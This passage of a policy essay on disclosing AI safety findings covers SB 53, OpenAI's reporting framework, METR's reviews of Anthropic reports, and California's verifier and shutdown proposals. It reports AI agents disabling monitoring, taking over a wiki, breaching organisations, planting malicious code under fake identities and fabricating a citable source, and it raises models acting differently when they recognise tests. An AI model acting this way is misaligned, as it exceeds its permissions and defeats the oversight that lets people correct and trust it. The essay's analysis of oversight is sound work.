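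OpenAI's new disclosure policy is better evidence that publicity changes what developers do. In the spring of 2026, the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, which carries a Reuters report. Reuters made the episode public in early September. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, but promised to write criteria for such cases.

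On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy on which cases it would disclose, along with six reports. The news coverage could explain why it acted then, since OpenAI had already known about the wiki for months.

Other pressures were building at the same time. The Hugging Face attack had already drawn criticism, Amodei had just called for a slower pace of AI development, and state attorneys general were taking an interest. California served its subpoena two weeks after the new policy and sued two months after it, so neither can have caused the policy. But OpenAI may have expected legal trouble, and it presented the policy as a first step towards standards for the whole industry. The coverage most likely forced OpenAI to make a decision that month that it could otherwise have postponed.

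OpenAI's policy on reporting unexpected model behaviour mainly changes what the company tells people rather than how it tests models. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within 12. OpenAI set no deadline for complex cases, which could include the most serious ones.

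In one of the first six cases, from October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Under the new timetable, the public might have learned of this within weeks rather than after 11 months.

Publicity can also influence companies that had no part in the original incident. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. Anthropic may already have been investigating, but OpenAI's announcement gave every developer a reason to search its records for similar escapes. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have given them that reason unless the agency had passed on a warning. OSHA's press releases similarly changed conduct at workplaces that inspectors had not fined.

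Politicians also responded to the public incidents. Reuters reports that members of Congress have proposed a bill requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. Six companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. There is no public sign that a confidential filing prompted either step.

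### Whether publication makes developers test less

Companies have some reason to fear that their own words will be used against them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's lawsuit draws on OpenAI's public admission that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and on its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta also noted that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Lawyers might respond to the complaint by advising other developers to disclose less.

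Anthropic's decision to keep AISI from testing Mythos 5.1 could also support the objection. In the weeks before Mythos 5.1 was released, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake identities to get it approved. Ticong notes that Anthropic currently limits Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Anthropic may have kept AISI out because the earlier findings embarrassed it, because the tests had proved dangerous, or for some other reason.

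There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI published its finding about supervision in early November, even though the finding made its models look harder to control and the company was already under hostile scrutiny. Bonta had subpoenaed it more than a month earlier. OpenAI may become less willing to publish such research now that the finding has appeared in a lawsuit.

Confidentiality would not remove the incentives to write less and test less, since investigators can subpoena private assessments, and a company that doesn't run a test has nothing to summarise for Cal OES or the public. The company would have more to fear from publication, because customers, investors and reporters might also react. A duty to run certain tests would address the incentive to skip them more directly than confidentiality does.

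Cal OES could help settle the question by comparing the private summaries with what the same companies publish about the same models. If the summaries contain failed tests and disagreements among engineers that never appear in the public reports, secrecy is probably making the companies somewhat more candid. If the summaries read like the public reports, secrecy is having very little effect on candour.

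### When safety reports become marketing

The other objection is that public reports become advertisements. When a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about risk. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. The company was considering selling shares to the public at the time. OpenAI likewise wrote that its work with government testers had led to "meaningful improvements" in widely used products.

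A report can promote a company and still be informative. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of certain simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The comparison presents the new model as an improvement, but customers can also see from it how often that model failed in the test. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. OpenAI's six reports are less informative because, according to the company, they don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

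*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends independent checks on companies' safety claims. Private filings need them just as much, because a company can send Cal OES a flattering summary that competitors, former employees and outside researchers will never see and so cannot dispute. Public promises also carry a legal risk that private ones largely avoid. Bonta could base his deception claim on OpenAI's public statements. If OpenAI had made the same promises only in a confidential summary, they could have misled only Cal OES, not customers.

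## Ways to divide a safety report between regulator and public

SB 53 exempts the whole of an internal-use summary from public records requests, including its least sensitive parts. Legislators could instead decide separately which facts to release, who may read the rest, when each fact becomes public, and who chooses what to redact.

### What an AI filing may need to hide

Anthropic removed text from the public version of its 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. It says some passages would directly increase the risk of misuse, and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Anthropic itself judges whether the public benefit is enough, though it asks reviewers to comment on its choices.

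There are good reasons to withhold four kinds of content from the public. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may include correct instructions. A description of a security flaw helps attackers until the company fixes the flaw. Publishing personal data, such as a user's conversation with a chatbot, can harm that person, though a company can usually remove the name and still publish the finding. Publishing a real trade secret, such as a new training method, could let rivals copy work they have not paid for.

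It is much harder to justify hiding that a company assessed a model, when it did so, which danger threshold the model reached or which remedy the company chose. There are exceptions. For example, an assessment of an unreleased model may reveal to rivals that the model exists, but the public version could identify the model by a number instead of its name.

The hypothetical developer whose model switched off its monitoring program could divide its finding like this:

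| Part of the finding | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company assessed the model in January | Everyone | At once |
| The model disabled monitoring in about one long task in 200 | Everyone | At once |
| Staff may now use the model only with a second monitor | Everyone | At once |
| How the model disabled the monitor | Officials and an independent verifier, then everyone | After the repair |
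| The training method that probably caused the behaviour | Officials and a verifier | Not while it remains a trade secret |
| The names of the engineers who disagreed about the danger | The verifier | Never, though the public learns at once that they disagreed |

### A public register of filings

The design that takes the least work is a public list of who filed each document, what kind it was, when it arrived and which model it covered. If six developers filed every three months, California would add 24 lines a year to the list. Anyone could see if a company had missed a quarter.

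A dispute over TikTok shows how much such a small fact can matter. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of important new features before launching them. In spring 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission asked for the risk assessment, did not get it by the deadline and said so publicly on 22 April. People could understand that complaint without reading any of TikTok's files. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. Publicity was only part of the pressure, because the Commission had also threatened to suspend the rewards itself.

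A register fails if companies file on time but write nothing useful, which is a weakness of China's public list of registered AI services. Including the threshold reached and the remedy chosen in each entry would help. California could also record whether an official has read each filing, which would put some pressure on Cal OES as well as the companies.

### Redacted reports and Europe's online platforms

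A company can also publish the document itself with passages removed and a reason given for each removal. Companies have done this for several years under the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services might spread illegal content or harm elections, children and public health, among other things.

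The platforms send the full assessments to the Commission and a national regulator. They may cut confidential information from the public version, along with anything that could expose security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The Act requires them to explain each cut to the regulators, but not to the public. SB 53 is stricter about explaining cuts in the documents that developers must publish.

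The first platforms had to complete their assessments by the end of August 2023. Each then hired an outside auditor to check its compliance with the Act, and had three months after receiving the audit to publish. Most of the public versions therefore came out in late November 2024, about 15 months after the platforms had finished the assessments.

In March 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a network of digital rights organisations, published an initial analysis of these reports. It found that the platforms wrote mostly about what users post and much less about how their own designs, such as video recommendation systems, might cause harm. The platforms listed many safeguards but gave few figures to show whether these worked.

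The network, which campaigns for strict enforcement, could read only the public versions, so its members could not tell whether a platform had removed its figures or never collected them. The Commission can check this because it has both versions, and it could publish a short comparison without revealing what the platforms cut.

Redaction takes staff time and leads to arguments over individual sentences. Worse, lawyers may make the original vague because they know most of it will be published. Redacting less would then reveal nothing informative.

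### Publishing later

Delayed publication suits security flaws because the reason for secrecy ends when the company fixes them. People who find flaws in software often give the maker 90 days before publishing them. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and it works best if the maker cannot extend it alone. If an AI developer could decide when publication was safe, it could keep a finding secret for years while it worked on a difficult repair. An official should have to approve any extension and publish the new date.

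Delay hurts customers, who keep using the model without knowing about the problem. AI models also change so quickly that by the time a delayed report comes out, the company may already have a more capable model than the one it describes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took from 6 March to 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither its report nor METR's review covered. With a delay of 15 months, as in Europe, most AI risk reports would be useful only as historical records.

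### Why totals fail when six companies file

SB 53 already requires Cal OES to start publishing anonymised information about incidents in January 2027. Anonymity works for pilots who report to NASA because thousands of people could have written any report in a given month. In California, perhaps six large developers will file, so readers may be able to guess which one a report came from.

Suppose California reports that its six companies had 12 incidents in a year. Three of them have already announced five, three and two of their own, which leaves two incidents for the other three companies. If one of those three had one incident, it can work out that the last one happened at one of two rivals, and a sentence describing the incident would probably reveal which. The federal agency that runs Medicare normally withholds any count of patients from one to ten, because readers might recognise the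 patients. Under the same rule, California could publish how many of its six companies had a problem only if none did.

Customers would also learn very little from the totals. A total of 12 incidents could mean two at each of six companies or 12 at one of them. Averages can mislead even more. If five developers put the yearly chance of a serious loss of control at 0.1% and the sixth puts it at 14.5%, the average is 2.5%. A customer who relied on that figure would put the risk at the sixth company at about a sixth of its own estimate, and the risk at each of the other five at 25 times theirs.

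Totals are easy to publish, and legislators can use them to see whether reports are becoming more common. But with so few companies, it makes more sense to withhold the technical detail than the company's name.

### What METR could read

A state could also leave review of the full text to an independent verifier. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has done this for Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. These reports assess whether a model acting on its own could contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by weakening safety research or poisoning the data used to train its successors.

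The first of these reports covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model in training for writing down suspicious reasoning. Such a penalty could teach the model to hide that reasoning. Anthropic replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

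Before the revisions, METR had listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. Its published review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, including some new ones. Much of the review's benefit therefore came from improving the report, which readers could see without knowing what had changed. METR still relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model, which it could not verify. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers.

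In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic blacked out five passages. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged each by four tests:

- How much had Anthropic removed?
- Was its stated reason sound?
- Had it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's?
- Did the missing text matter to any of METR's disagreements with the report?

METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one. METR also found that Anthropic had mislabeled one passage as removed to protect intellectual property. The passage contained no intellectual property, but it was commercially sensitive.

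The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR learned more from Anthropic's answers to over two dozen questions. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR found that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had then given those tasks a basic check. Anthropic had not included any of this in the report, even in the redacted text. A verifier who can ask questions is therefore much more useful than one who can only read the unredacted document.

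METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found parts of the argument weak. In particular, the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A verifier would not have that reassurance about a model that only the company's staff use, the kind that California's confidential summaries cover.

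### A survey of 16 employees

METR was more critical of another Anthropic report from February 2026, which argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research in dangerous fields. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to the software around it.

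Five of them had at first given other answers, as Anthropic disclosed when it released the model. Anthropic had then contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly changed their answer. METR asked for a correction and expected Anthropic to make one, according to METR (2026).

A bigger problem was that the questionnaire, which the public had not seen, offered no answer more sceptical than a chance of "less than 50%". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 1% or at 49%. METR judged the evidence inadequate but accepted Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

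This is the strongest evidence so far that a verifier can tell the public something a company's own report does not. But publication depended on Anthropic's goodwill, because a nondisclosure agreement let the company veto both 2026 reviews. It never did, though METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR could tell people it was reviewing the reports, so they might have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR wants companies in future reviews to have a say only over redactions.

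A company can also skip outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of its risk reports but had not asked for one of the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had redacted an incident in that report, and an auditor could have told the public whether the incident mattered without describing it.

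Other developers have accepted similar scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

### California's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. In response, the Government Operations Agency wrote an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI.

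| | SB 53 | The proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed verifiers test models during training, development and use |
| What officials receive | A summary of the company's assessment | The verifiers' unredacted findings |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
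| Dangerous models | No power to stop them | Officials can order an immediate shutdown |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who manage these risks | Also contractors and former employees |

The new incident rules would cover losses of control like the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). A 48-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report that attack within that time of announcing its role.

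California officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency. The state could also limit how far companies use AI to develop more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

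None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers, CalMatters reports. California already has two new laws on verifiers. SB 813 requires the state to certify them by January 2028, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. But neither law requires companies to use a verifier or auditor, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

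Together, unredacted findings and a shutdown power would address two weaknesses of the present filings. A 30-day shutdown would cost the hypothetical company that earns $10 million a day $300 million. Suppose a verifier's report raised the chance that officials read about a danger to 0.9 and the chance that they understand it to 0.8. If they then had a 0.1 chance of ordering the shutdown, the pressure on a company that honestly reported a high risk would rise from nothing to $21.6 million, enough to justify about two days' delay. The chance of an order would be much lower for a danger that was serious but not imminent.

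### Cost, security and independence

Verification is expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is 0.08% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but a lot for a non-profit. The November report also suggests a surcharge on the fees companies pay verifiers, to help fund a public computing centre. This would give companies another reason to buy the smallest audit the law allows.

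OpenAI provided the $400,000 of access for free, and METR used it to run a model from the same family as the ones that had joined the attack. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it relies on developers for access. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with companies so that the companies keep working with them.

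The November report suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies, so that verifiers would not have to please companies to get work. Under its proposal, the state could also revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked expertise. In Illinois, the developer still chooses its auditor.

Having the state assign verifiers would not end every conflict of interest, because few people have the necessary expertise and they change jobs often. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, is now at Anthropic and welcomed California's proposals on the company's behalf. An adviser on the report is at OpenAI. Banning verifiers from working for a company they had recently assessed would help, but it would also make them harder to recruit.

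Every extra copy of an unredacted report increases the risk of theft. If the developer, the state and two verifiers each had a 1% chance of a breach in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 4%. The Illinois rule that lets developers forbid copies reduces this risk. But an auditor who can't keep a copy of the evidence may find it harder to defend a critical finding when the company disputes it.

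The shutdown power could also make companies less candid, because a shutdown would hurt an AI developer even more than a redesign would have hurt the hypothetical valve maker. The developer could still keep its engineers' doubts out of the written assessment, so the verifier would need to test the model and question the engineers directly.
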